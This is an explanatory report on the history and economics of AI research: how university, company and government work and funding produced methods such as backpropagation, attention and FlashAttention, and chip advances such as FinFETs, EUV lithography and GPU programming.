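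Because the group released its code, companies could use the method almost at once. In February 2023, nine months after the paper, Meta reported that it had trained its first LLaMA model with software that included part of FlashAttention. In March, the developers of PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to write their models, built FlashAttention into version 2.0. People could then benefit from it without having read the paper, by calling PyTorch's standard attention function on suitable hardware.

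Dao, by then affiliated with Princeton as well as Stanford, published FlashAttention-2 in July 2023. It ran about twice as fast as the original. FlashAttention-3 followed in July 2024 and made attention on H100 chips another 1.5 to 2 times faster. Its co-authors included researchers from Nvidia, Meta and other companies, which helped develop FlashAttention once it had proved useful. FlashAttention-3 relied partly on warp specialization, a method that Stanford researchers had published in 2014 and that became valuable a decade later, when new chips suited it.

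It is unclear how much longer companies would have taken without the Stanford group. Google's researchers had already found the memory saving and Nvidia had fast code for short texts, so one of them might well have combined these advances within a year or two. But that company might have kept the result to itself, whereas the Stanford group made its work available to everyone.

### Secrecy runs mostly one way

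A company can read any university paper and copy its code without telling anyone, but university researchers can seldom do the same with a company's best methods. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

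许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, describes a study in which Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues searched for scientific papers from all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value above $1 billion. More than half of the companies had no papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more such papers. The study leaves out blog posts and companies such as Google and Meta, so it understates how much the industry discloses.

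Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, told 许 that drug companies can publish their findings and still protect them with patents, whereas AI companies often get little in return for disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited the Transformer as a warning to companies, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid to use it. Fear of losing trade secrets also affects safety checks. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish.

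Secrecy leads outsiders to repeat work. Brandizzi, in *The SOTA Trap*, complains that after a leading laboratory publishes a vague paper, hundreds of doctoral students and researchers spend three to six months guessing the missing details. Those figures are impressions, but DeepSeek's R1 is a clear case of the problem. DeepSeek released the model without its training data and code, and Hugging Face then started a public project to rebuild the missing parts. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that unpublished safety work also causes duplication, both between companies and with outside researchers.

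Secrecy also makes it difficult to say how much companies have discovered. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to estimate this from the results. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, and fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

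C is training compute. The period term captures improvements that all developers share, and the developer term captures how much better one company's models score than other models from the same period with the same compute. Dividing a term by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. For example, Microsoft's advantage over small developers was about 1.41, and 10^(1.41/0.79) is roughly 61, so its models performed as if they had used about 61 times as much compute. The factor was 2.3 for DeepSeek and 7.5 for shared progress over the whole period.

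Differences between companies were thus sometimes larger than all the progress they shared, at least among smaller models. But at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to training compute, which would mean that secret methods contribute fairly little.

Both results have limitations. A developer can be efficient without having secrets, because the developer term also includes good data and training on the outputs of stronger models. Microsoft, which has the highest factor, published reports on small models that it had trained partly on such outputs. The frontier result relies on outside estimates of training compute. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, as Kaplan has said, this approach would give the company too little credit for its methods. The data also end in March 2025, before much of the recent progress in reasoning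 training.

The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, was encouraging academics to do open research because frontier companies now share less of theirs. More open research would help other universities and smaller companies, but it would also help the frontier companies, which could combine the new public methods with their own private ones.

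### What new methods cost to develop

Universities could still make many of these advances with modest hardware. Barnett found that about half of the 36 methods needed no more compute than training OpenAI's GPT-2 did in 2019, and that a similar share needed hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. Nine methods needed almost no training compute, because researchers only had to show that a calculation gave the same answer more efficiently.

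Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations. Barnett estimates that 21 of the 36 methods needed no more than that, including six of the seven from universities but only 15 of the 29 from companies. The university method that needed more was annealing on high-quality data. The table below shows what different amounts of compute would cost today if H100s ran at 40 percent of full speed and rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. It also shows how long each amount would take on four H100s, because the typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs.

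| Experiments | Operations | Rental cost | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $40 to $80 | 7 hours |
| FlashAttention | 6 × 10²⁰ | $650 to $1,300 | 4 to 5 days |
| Limit equal to GPT-2's training | 2 × 10²¹ | $2,100 to $4,200 | 2 weeks |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 1.05 × 10²³ | $110,000 to $220,000 | 2 years |

Almost any computer science department had enough compute to develop the Transformer, even with 2017 hardware, so a lack of compute at universities does not explain why it came from Google. The Chinchilla scaling law required more compute, because DeepMind had to train many models of different sizes to find it.

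These estimates are minimums. Papers seldom report failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones, and researchers often test a method at larger scales only in later work. The hardware estimate is also missing data for 13 of the 36 entries. Several of those used very large amounts of compute, so fewer than half of the 36 may have needed no more than eight H100s.

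Research that uses little compute can still require many chips. Narayanan and colleagues used a negligible number of operations by Barnett's measure, but they needed thousands of GPUs working together to test their method. A university group could do such work on a public supercomputer if it had access to many chips for a few hours, even if it could not get enough time to train a large model.

New methods are becoming more expensive to develop. Among methods that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the power of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.1. Computing per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. Part of the rise may come from the choice of models, because many of the latest and most expensive methods are Meta's and DeepSeek's own, which these companies could test at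 nearly full size.

If the trend continues, the median method that needs significant compute will take about 10²⁴ operations in 2028, according to Barnett. On the table's assumptions, that would cost $1 million to $2 million and take a group with four H100s about 20 years. A few leading universities could afford such a project occasionally, but most would need a company or a national computing center to provide the chips.

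Small experiments will still produce useful methods, especially ways to speed up a calculation, because researchers can often prove that the result stays the same. They are less reliable for finding something like the next Transformer, because they understate the benefit of methods whose advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of these methods might make small models worse.

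## The older discoveries behind deep learning and who paid for them

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both learn by backpropagation, which three researchers in the United States popularized in 1986 with support from a Navy contract. Barnett's catalogue omits it, along with most other ideas that developers now take for granted. Many of these ideas came from universities, telephone companies and a Japanese broadcaster between 1980 and 2014.

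| Discovery | Where | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Neocognitron, the first convolutional design, 1980 | NHK, Tokyo | Japan's public broadcaster, from household fees |
| Reinforcement learning with neuron-like units, 1983 | University of Massachusetts | US Air Force |
| Backpropagation in neural networks, 1986 | University of California, San Diego; Carnegie Mellon | US Navy; System Development Foundation |
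| Temporal-difference learning, 1988 | GTE Laboratories, Massachusetts | GTE, a telephone company |
| Convolutional networks with backpropagation, 1989 | Bell Labs, New Jersey | AT&T |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM), 1997 | Technical University of Munich; IDSIA, Switzerland | German Research Foundation |
| Neural language model, 2003 | University of Montreal | NSERC and two Canadian research networks |
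| ImageNet, 2009 | Princeton | NSF; Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo |
| AlexNet, 2012 | University of Toronto | The paper names no funder; CIFAR supported the group's leader |
| Attention, 2014 | University of Montreal; Jacobs University Bremen | NSERC, CIFAR, other Canadian public bodies; one company |

NSERC is Canada's main public funder of science and engineering. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, combines government money with private donations.

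### Backpropagation

When a network with several layers gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which weights caused the error. A researcher could change each weight slightly and run the network again, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for every update. Backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight at once, using about as much computation as a few runs.

Take a network with only two weights in a row. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, so the output is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4. The correct output is 1. If the error is half the squared difference, it comes to 0.18. The calculation then runs backwards:

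- The slope of the error with respect to the output is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.
- The second weight receives a signal of 1 (2 × 0.5), so its slope is −0.6 × 1 = −0.6.
- The slope at the middle of the network is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24, and the first weight receives a signal of 2, so its slope is −0.24 × 2 = −0.48.

Moving each weight against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size gives weights of 0.548 and 0.46. The output rises to 0.504 and the error falls to 0.12. Real networks also apply a curved function at each unit, which adds one more factor at each step.

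Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that the units in the middle of a network could learn useful concepts through back-propagation. They trained one network on 100 of the 104 facts, such as who was whose aunt, in two family trees, and it correctly inferred the other four. Some units had come to represent people's generation or nationality, although nobody had labelled these properties. Language models represent words in a similar way.

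The Navy funded Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's work on backpropagation through the Office of Naval Research's personnel and training programs, not as a computing project, according to their 1985 paper, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. Psychologists were the most interested in the result at first. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes Geoffrey Hinton recalling that the representations interested them, and that machine learning researchers later lost interest in backpropagation.

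Others had found the method earlier. Henry Kelley, at the aircraft maker Grumman, and Arthur Bryson published the underlying calculation in 1960 and 1961 for control problems such as choosing a flight path. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of LSTM, traces the general method to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis in Finland. Linnainmaa wrote working code but did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed the link to neural networks in a 1974 Harvard dissertation and applied the method to them in 1981. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each found versions of it by 1985.

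Schmidhuber has a stake in disputes over credit, but *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a similar history, and Hinton has agreed that many people invented backpropagation before 1986.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across an image to detect a pattern, such as an edge, wherever it appears. In an early layer of LeNet-5, a network from AT&T, a 5 × 5 filter slides over a 32 × 32 pixel image and produces a map of 28 × 28 values. The filter has 25 weights and one adjustable constant. If every pixel had its own connection to every value in the map, the layer would need about 800,000 weights for that one map, and far more training data to set them.

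The neocognitron's design came from neuroscience. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber starts with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1962 described cells in the visual cortex that respond to simple features and others that respond to more complex ones. Kunihiko Fukushima copied that arrangement when he built the neocognitron at NHK's research laboratories. NHK is neither a private company nor a university, and it had a practical interest in how people see images.

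LeCun combined the design with backpropagation, first as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto and then at AT&T's Bell Labs. In 1989 his team there trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, and banks began using a later version to read checks in 1996. That year AT&T split up, and LeCun's group moved on to other work. AT&T had turned the idea into a product within a decade, but it stopped the research before computers could handle ordinary photographs.

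### Reinforcement learning

Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began working on reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, on a project for the Air Force about networks of neuron-like units. They wanted to know how a system could learn from rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. Sutton's answer, temporal-difference learning, came out in 1988, after a move to GTE. It adjusts each prediction towards the next one:

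new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × next value − old value)

Here α is the learning rate and γ controls how much later rewards are discounted. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning a game at 0.5 and, one move later, at 0.7. If there has been no reward yet, α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.52. It can therefore learn before the game ends.

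Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined this rule with backpropagation in TD-Gammon, which by 1992 played backgammon at close to the level of the best humans. The research programme came from a university, the rule from one company and its first striking use from another. Modern reasoning training relies more on a related family of methods, which Ronald Williams described in 1992 at Northeastern University. Williams had also co-written the 1986 backpropagation paper.

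### Learning from language

Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carry information forward from each step to the next. They were hard to train because the error signal shrinks as it travels back through the steps. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. Sepp Hochreiter identified the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, and Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues published their own analysis in 1994. LSTM, which Hochreiter published with Schmidhuber in 1997, adds a memory cell with a path that keeps the multiplier close to 1.

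Another difficulty was that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, so almost every sequence given to a model will be new. In 2003, Bengio's group in Montreal addressed this by giving each word a list of numbers that the network adjusted during training. Words with similar uses ended up with similar numbers, so the network could apply what it had learned about one sentence to another that used different words.

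The method predicted text better than the standard approach but needed a great deal of computing for its time. Five passes through 14 million words of news took three weeks on 40 processors.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li began planning ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2006. The finished version had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that a mentor told Li in 2007 that the idea had gone "way too far", and that many people doubted the algorithms of the day would benefit from so much data. Li has said that reviewers also rejected applications for federal grants to build ImageNet.

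ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton researchers had built with early support from the Navy and other federal agencies. Fei-Fei Li's team paid people to label the images through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The 2009 paper's acknowledgements list an NSF grant to one author and research grants from four technology companies.

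In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on 1.2 million of these images. Given five guesses per image, it missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry in that year's contest. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards in a bedroom at home (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). He had already written software for training such networks on CIFAR-10, a small set of images named after the Canadian institute that helped pay for it.

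In 2007 Nvidia had released CUDA, a system that let people program its graphics chips for other work. Without those chips, the training run would have been impractical for two students. They also needed ImageNet for a large enough set of pictures.

### Attention

Translation networks of 2014 squeezed a whole sentence into a single list of numbers and then wrote the translation from that list. Long sentences suffered badly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for each word and let the network decide which of them to use at each step. For the i-th word of the translation, the network gives each source word j a relevance score e, turns the scores into proportions, and takes a weighted average of the lists h:

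weight of word j = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

context for word i = Σⱼ (weight of word j) × hⱼ

If three source words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network learns through backpropagation how to assign the scores, so nobody has to label which French word corresponds to which English one.

The team compared networks with and without attention on English-to-French translation, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. Longer training raised it to 28.5, still below the 33.3 of a conventional system that used tables of phrases. On sentences containing only words it knew, that network scored slightly higher than the conventional system, 36.2 to 35.6. One of the sentences to be translated described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as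 a health care worker". The network without attention changed this to the doctor's state of health, while the one with attention translated it correctly.

Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues thank NSERC, CIFAR, the Canada Research Chairs program, and two public computing networks, Calcul Québec and Compute Canada. A company, Planet Intelligent Systems, also supported Bahdanau, who was then at Jacobs University in Bremen. The longest training run took 252 hours on one graphics card. A single H100 could now do the same run in a few hours.

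In the same month, Sutskever and two colleagues at Google published a translation network that kept the single list of numbers but used larger LSTMs and eight GPUs. Google could afford to scale up the existing design, while the academic group removed its bottleneck. Three years later, Google published the Transformer, a network built around attention.

### From discovery to use

The lag between a discovery and its use depends on what counts as use, so for each discovery the table below gives both an early success on a narrow task, where there was one, and the first system that led a large field of AI.

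| Discovery | Early success | Leading system |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | Bell Labs postcode reader, 1989 (3 years) | AlexNet, 2012 (26 years) |
| Convolutional design, 1980 | Bell Labs postcode reader, 1989 (9 years) | AlexNet, 2012 (32 years) |
| Temporal-difference learning, 1988 | TD-Gammon, 1992 (4 years) | DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 (27 years) |
| LSTM, 1997 | Handwriting contests, 2009 (12 years) | Google speech recognition, 2015 (18 years) |
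| Neural language model, 2003 | Ranking of candidate translations, 2006 (3 years) | Google Translate, 2016 (13 years) |
| ImageNet, 2009 | – | AlexNet, 2012 (3 years) |
| Attention, 2014 | – | Google Translate, 2016 (2 years) |

The discoveries took from two or three years to about three decades to reach a leading system, with a median of 18 years. Counting backpropagation from Linnainmaa's thesis would lengthen its lag to 42 years. Early successes usually came within a decade, so researchers had some evidence that the ideas worked long before they could build anything commercially important with them.

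The two most recent discoveries have by far the shortest lags, partly because they are so recent. An idea from 2014 cannot yet have a lag of 20 years, and any idea from that year that won't matter until 2035 is missing from the table. There is also good reason to expect science to reach products faster now, because by 2014 large companies had the chips, data and staff to try a promising method at once.

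### Exchange between universities and companies

The best-known account of how computing research reaches industry is the "tire tracks" diagram, named for its parallel lines. It shows university research, company research and products over several decades, with arrows where ideas or people moved between them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, first published it in 1995 and have updated it several times. Their *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) gives neural networks as an example of research that universities are well placed to do because it has no immediate application. Federal agencies funded early research on neural networks partly to understand the brain, and deep learning eventually grew out of that research.

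In deep learning, people and ideas moved in both directions between universities and industry. LeCun took ideas from Toronto to Bell Labs and later became a professor in New York. Bengio also worked at Bell Labs before going to Montreal. University researchers needed Nvidia's chips and Amazon's labelling service, and Google bought the small company that AlexNet's creators had set up. The National Academies also point out that some research succeeds only with industry's help, because universities lack the data or equipment.

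The diagram is limited evidence about funding. The National Academies' preface says that the National Science Foundation paid for the 2020 edition and that people had used earlier versions in presentations to Congress. The arrows reflect the judgement of well-informed experts, but those experts started from industries that succeeded and worked backwards. An arrow from a university project to a product does not show that the product would have come later without the project.

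### Whether companies would have found these ideas anyway

For much of the period between 1986 and 2012, neural networks had little commercial value. Statistical methods with firmer mathematical foundations did as well or better on most tasks. A company that needed results within a few years had little reason to fund LSTM research in 1997, and AT&T lost interest even though its network was already reading checks. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio kept working on neural networks at universities, and from 2004 they took part in a CIFAR program that Hinton led. On this view, deep learning needed funders who did not expect a product.

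Governments lost interest too, which complicates this argument. The Navy had backed the perceptron, an early neural network, and a 1958 newspaper report said the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious, according to CNA (2020), an American research organisation. After a 1969 book set out the limits of such networks, federal money for them dried up for about 15 years. Alspector and Dietterich (2020) report in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* that DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks in 1987, began a two-year trial program in 1988 and funded the field for eight years in all. Support then fell again until a deep learning program began in 2009. Both writers acknowledge DARPA's support, but their account is not simply flattering, since it includes these gaps in funding.

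The field therefore survived because funders in several countries had different aims and at least one was usually willing to pay, not because public agencies foresaw deep learning. The Navy wanted to know how people learn, and the Air Force was interested in adaptive systems. When American support was weak, Canada and Germany still supported some of the work. Private money also came from many sources. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes the early roles that the Rockefeller Foundation, IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs played in AI.

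Researchers made some of these discoveries more than once, which is a reason to think that no single grant mattered much. At least four people or groups found backpropagation before Rumelhart or at about the same time. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, a Swiss team under Schmidhuber won four image-recognition contests with DanNet, a convolutional network that ran on GPUs. In 2013, Alex Graves used a mechanism similar to attention to generate handwriting, though it could only move forward through the text. Graves and colleagues at DeepMind published a more flexible version within two months of the Montreal paper. If Bahdanau had studied something else, developers would probably still have had attention by 2015.

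But most of these rival discoverers also worked at universities or had recently come from them. Graves did the handwriting work at the University of Toronto before moving to DeepMind. Repeated discovery shows that one researcher could replace another, but not that companies could have replaced all of them. Backpropagation also shows that after someone finds a method, others still have to be persuaded to use it. Linnainmaa's thesis had no visible effect on neural networks for years, and researchers overlooked Werbos's work until Parker came across it. The 1986 paper mattered because it convinced people that the method was worth using.

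Computing power poses a more serious challenge. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation end up working best, by a large margin. The cost of computing kept falling exponentially, so designs that built in human knowledge helped for a while and then fell behind. Sutton is advising researchers and makes no claim about funding, but his conclusion is uncomfortable for funders. If neural networks had to wait for cheap GPUs, it may not matter exactly when someone invented them. LSTM might have reached Google's speech recognition in 2015 even if Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published it five years later.

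Alspector and Dietterich agree that earlier researchers could not train deep networks largely because they lacked computing power. They also describe money spent too early. DARPA supported special chips for neural networks around 1990, but ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that they made most of this work obsolete.

However, researchers kept improving LSTM in the meantime. The original LSTM had no way to clear its memory, and Schmidhuber's group added one in 2000. In 2006, Graves and colleagues found a way to train recurrent networks on speech without marking where each sound begins, and Google's 2015 system used their method. If work on LSTM had stopped in 1997, engineers would have had to make these improvements after fast chips arrived.

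Someone also has to pay to develop general methods. Sutton's own examples include a speech recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, in which statistical methods beat systems full of expert knowledge about language. Alspector and Dietterich report that in 1971 DARPA set a five-year target of recognising connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and under 10 percent errors of meaning, but did not specify how to reach it. James Baker, at Carnegie Mellon, tried a statistical model, and a later system called Harpy combined it with ideas from a rival project to exceed the target. The statistical approach won because it could make use of computing power, but public money had paid for its development.

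Losing any one of these papers would probably have delayed deep learning by months or a few years. The setback would have been much worse if all the publicly funded work on neural networks after 1986 had been missing. A company that wanted to use GPUs for image recognition in 2012 could have started from Bell Labs' old networks, but it would have had no ImageNet contest to prove the method in and few people who knew how to train neural networks. A delay of several years seems more likely than no delay or one lasting decades, although nobody can test this.

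### How far the history applies today

This history is a list of successes, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate of return on research funding. A fair calculation would also have to include the neural-network chips of 1990, the expert systems that absorbed much of DARPA's AI budget in the 1980s, and many forgotten projects. The return would probably still be favourable, because the successful projects cost little compared with what they made possible. But a funder could not use it to predict how much AI progress to expect from the next $100 million.

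In 1997 almost no company wanted to pay for research on recurrent networks, so a small public grant could keep the work going. Companies now spend far more than governments on improving large neural networks, and a public grant for similar work may only produce a result slightly sooner than a company would have. The closest parallel today to neural networks in the 1990s would be an approach that frontier companies ignore. Funders cannot easily pick the right one. The National Academies conclude that it is difficult to predict which research will prove useful quickly and which will take decades.

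Timing matters even more when estimating how funding affects the next few generations of models. A discovery made in 2026 would reach a leading system in 2044 if it had the median lag, or in 2028 if it spread as quickly as attention did. A change in science budgets can therefore affect frontier models this decade only through discoveries that spread quickly, or by changing the supply of chips or trained researchers.

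## Basic science behind AI chips

An AI chip is a piece of silicon with tens of billions of transistors, tiny switches that turn an electric current on and off. Physics and materials science make smaller switches possible, and optics makes it possible to print them. Computer architecture, the study of how to organise processors and their software, gets more useful calculation out of each chip. The FinFET transistor, extreme ultraviolet lithography, and general-purpose programming of graphics chips are advances with well-known histories, one from each of these areas.

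### The FinFET

Current in a transistor flows through a channel of silicon, and an electrode called the gate opens or closes that channel. In older, flat transistors, the gate controlled the channel only from above. As engineers made channels shorter, current leaked through even when the transistor was off, and chipmakers had to use higher voltages than they had planned.

In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), Chenming Hu of the University of California, Berkeley, described the extra power chips used because voltage had stopped falling in step with transistor size. Voltage had dropped from 2.5 volts at 250 nanometres to 1.3 at 130, but at 45 nanometres the industry still used 0.9 volts instead of 0.45. Power rises with the square of voltage, so chips used four times as much power as they would have at 0.45 volts.

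In a FinFET, the channel is a thin raised fin, and the gate covers its top and both sides. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the fins in Intel's first version were 8 nanometres wide and 34 high. The gate therefore covered about 76 nanometres of silicon around each fin (34 + 8 + 34), compared with 8 for a flat channel of the same width.

In 1996 DARPA asked for ideas for switches smaller than 25 nanometres, a tenth of the size then in production. Most people in the industry thought transistors could not shrink below 100 nanometres. Hu submitted a proposal, DARPA awarded the contract in 1997, and a team of three professors and 11 students and visiting researchers reported a working device in 1999. By the OECD's definitions this was applied research, because DARPA had a specific use in mind.

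Hu predicted that the FinFET would take about ten years to reach production, and Intel announced its version in May 2011. In the meantime, Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and others helped DARPA pay for the later Berkeley research (Rhodes 2011, *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET*). Manufacturers also had to learn to make every fin the same height and width, and to design circuits around them. Part of the delay came from a lack of need. "You never fix anything that's not broken," Hu told IEEE (2020), and flat transistors kept improving for another decade.

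Companies might have developed a similar transistor without DARPA. Digh Hisamoto and colleagues at Hitachi had built a fin-shaped transistor called DELTA in 1989, and Hisamoto later worked with the Berkeley team. *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005* (O'Reagan and Fleming, 2018) describes the FinFET as a continuation and recombination of earlier technologies. But it also finds that American chip companies, under pressure from Japanese rivals, had deliberately helped build a system in which universities did long-term research with federal money and guidance from industry, so the companies evidently did not expect to do all of this research themselves.

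The same DARPA contract supported a second design, which used a very thin, flat layer of silicon on an insulator. In 2011 Hu still thought both designs had a future. The second design now appears mainly in optical and radio chips, while FinFETs became standard in leading processors. FinFETs reached Nvidia's data-center chips with the P100 in 2016, 19 years after the contract.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

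Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

Some of the earliest research on extreme ultraviolet lithography came from telephone companies. Hiroo Kinoshita worked on it at Japan's NTT despite scepticism there, and scientists at Bell Labs published a demonstration with 13.8-nanometre light in 1991, according to doc.surf. In the 1980s, researchers at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, two American government laboratories, saw that their weapons research might be useful for printing chips, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet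 Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*.

The idea was unpopular at first. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore came home from an early talk vowing never to discuss it again. A week later Bill Brinkman, a company scientist at Bell Labs, called him and went on to persuade the US Department of Energy to fund research at the national laboratories.

Taxpayers paid for the earlier EUV research and for building up expertise at three national laboratories. From 1997, chipmakers funded the work of turning that research into a machine through a consortium called EUV LLC, whose members included Intel, Motorola, AMD, Micron, Infineon and IBM. The consortium hired the laboratories to continue the work, and private industry paid for all of the EUV research under this agreement, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet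 Chip-making Machine*. The program was planned for three years and later extended to six, according to Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008). The laboratories unveiled a full prototype in 2001.

ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, then spent most of two decades making EUV machines reliable and fast enough for factories. A major difficulty was the light source, in which a laser turns tin into hot plasma. Government scientists were still helping in 2016, when Lawrence Livermore and ASML simulated the plasma to find ways to get more light and less tin debris, according to the lab's *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* (2016). Volume production with EUV began around 2019, and Nvidia's H100 followed in 2022.

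According to *How ASML Got EUV*, American institutions spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on EUV, yet only a Dutch company makes the machines. This matters more for national leadership than for the worldwide pace of AI, because American developers can buy chips that a Taiwanese company makes on Dutch machines.

### Programming graphics chips

Graphics chips calculate the colours of many pixels at once, and the same ability suits the arithmetic in neural networks. In the early 2000s, however, scientists who wanted to use these chips for other work had to represent their data as images and their calculations as drawing instructions.

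Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004), in *Brook for GPUs*, let programmers run general calculations on graphics chips without having to express them as graphics operations. Their system, built at Stanford, extended the common programming language C with "streams" of data and small functions that the chip applies to every item in a stream. To add two lists of a million numbers, a programmer wrote the addition once and Brook translated it for the graphics chip. The team also worked out when a graphics chip would be faster than an ordinary processor.

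Both public and private money supported the work. *Stream Programming Environments* (Hanrahan, 2004) lists DARPA, the Department of Energy, ATI, IBM, Nvidia and Sony as funders. The chips came from a market that scientists had no part in creating. Hanrahan observed that games were driving sales, so every PC contained a powerful parallel computer worth about $50.

Ian Buck, Brook's lead author, joined Nvidia in 2005 to start CUDA with one other engineer, according to 3DTested's *Exclusive Interview*. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and AlexNet's creators used it five years later. William Dally and Pat Hanrahan write that government-funded academic research "directly led" to computing on GPUs. Both took part in that research, so they have an interest in crediting it, but Dally later became Nvidia's chief scientist and had little reason to play down the company's role. Buck's own account also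 supports their claim.

Nvidia's contribution was still large. Its rival AMD promoted Brook for a time, so both companies could build on Stanford's idea, but Nvidia kept investing in CUDA and won over most AI researchers.

| Advance | Public part | What companies added | First product or large-scale use | Early landmark in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET | DARPA-funded design and working device, 1997–1999 | Further funding, mass production, new circuits | Intel processors, 2011 (14 years) | Nvidia P100, 2016 (19 years) |
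| EUV lithography | National laboratories' research from the 1980s | Some early research, money for the prototype, ASML's machines | Chip factories, about 2019 (over 30 years) | Nvidia H100, 2022 (over 30 years) |
| GPU programming | Part of the funding for Brook, published in 2004 | Graphics chips, CUDA | CUDA, 2007 (3 years) | AlexNet, 2012 (8 years) |

New software could run on chips people already owned, while the FinFET and EUV required new factories. That probably explains most of the difference in speed.

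### Cheaper computing or higher spending

We can use logarithms again to divide the growth of training compute between cheaper computing and higher spending:

share from cheaper computing = ln(yearly growth in computing per dollar) / ln(yearly growth in training compute)

Older estimates from Epoch AI put growth in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year and growth in training compute at 4.1 times, which gives cheaper computing a share of 19 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has higher figures for both. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and computing per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. The share becomes

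ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40 / 1.61 = 25%

Higher spending accounts for the other three-quarters. The calculation implies that the cost of a training run grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5.

| Assumption | Computing per dollar | Training compute | Share from cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimates | 1.3 times a year | 4.1 times a year | 19% |
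| Latest estimates | 1.49 | 5 | 25% |
| Low end for computing per dollar | 1.36 | 5 | 19% |
| High end for computing per dollar | 1.66 | 5 | 31% |
| Slower growth in training compute | 1.49 | 2.5 | 44% |

The latest figures cover different periods, and progress in computing per dollar has been uneven. Epoch AI finds that it grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100, which also works out to 49 percent a year.

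Prices further complicate the measure because they include profit. If Nvidia raised its margin, computing per dollar would grow more slowly even if the science advanced just as fast.

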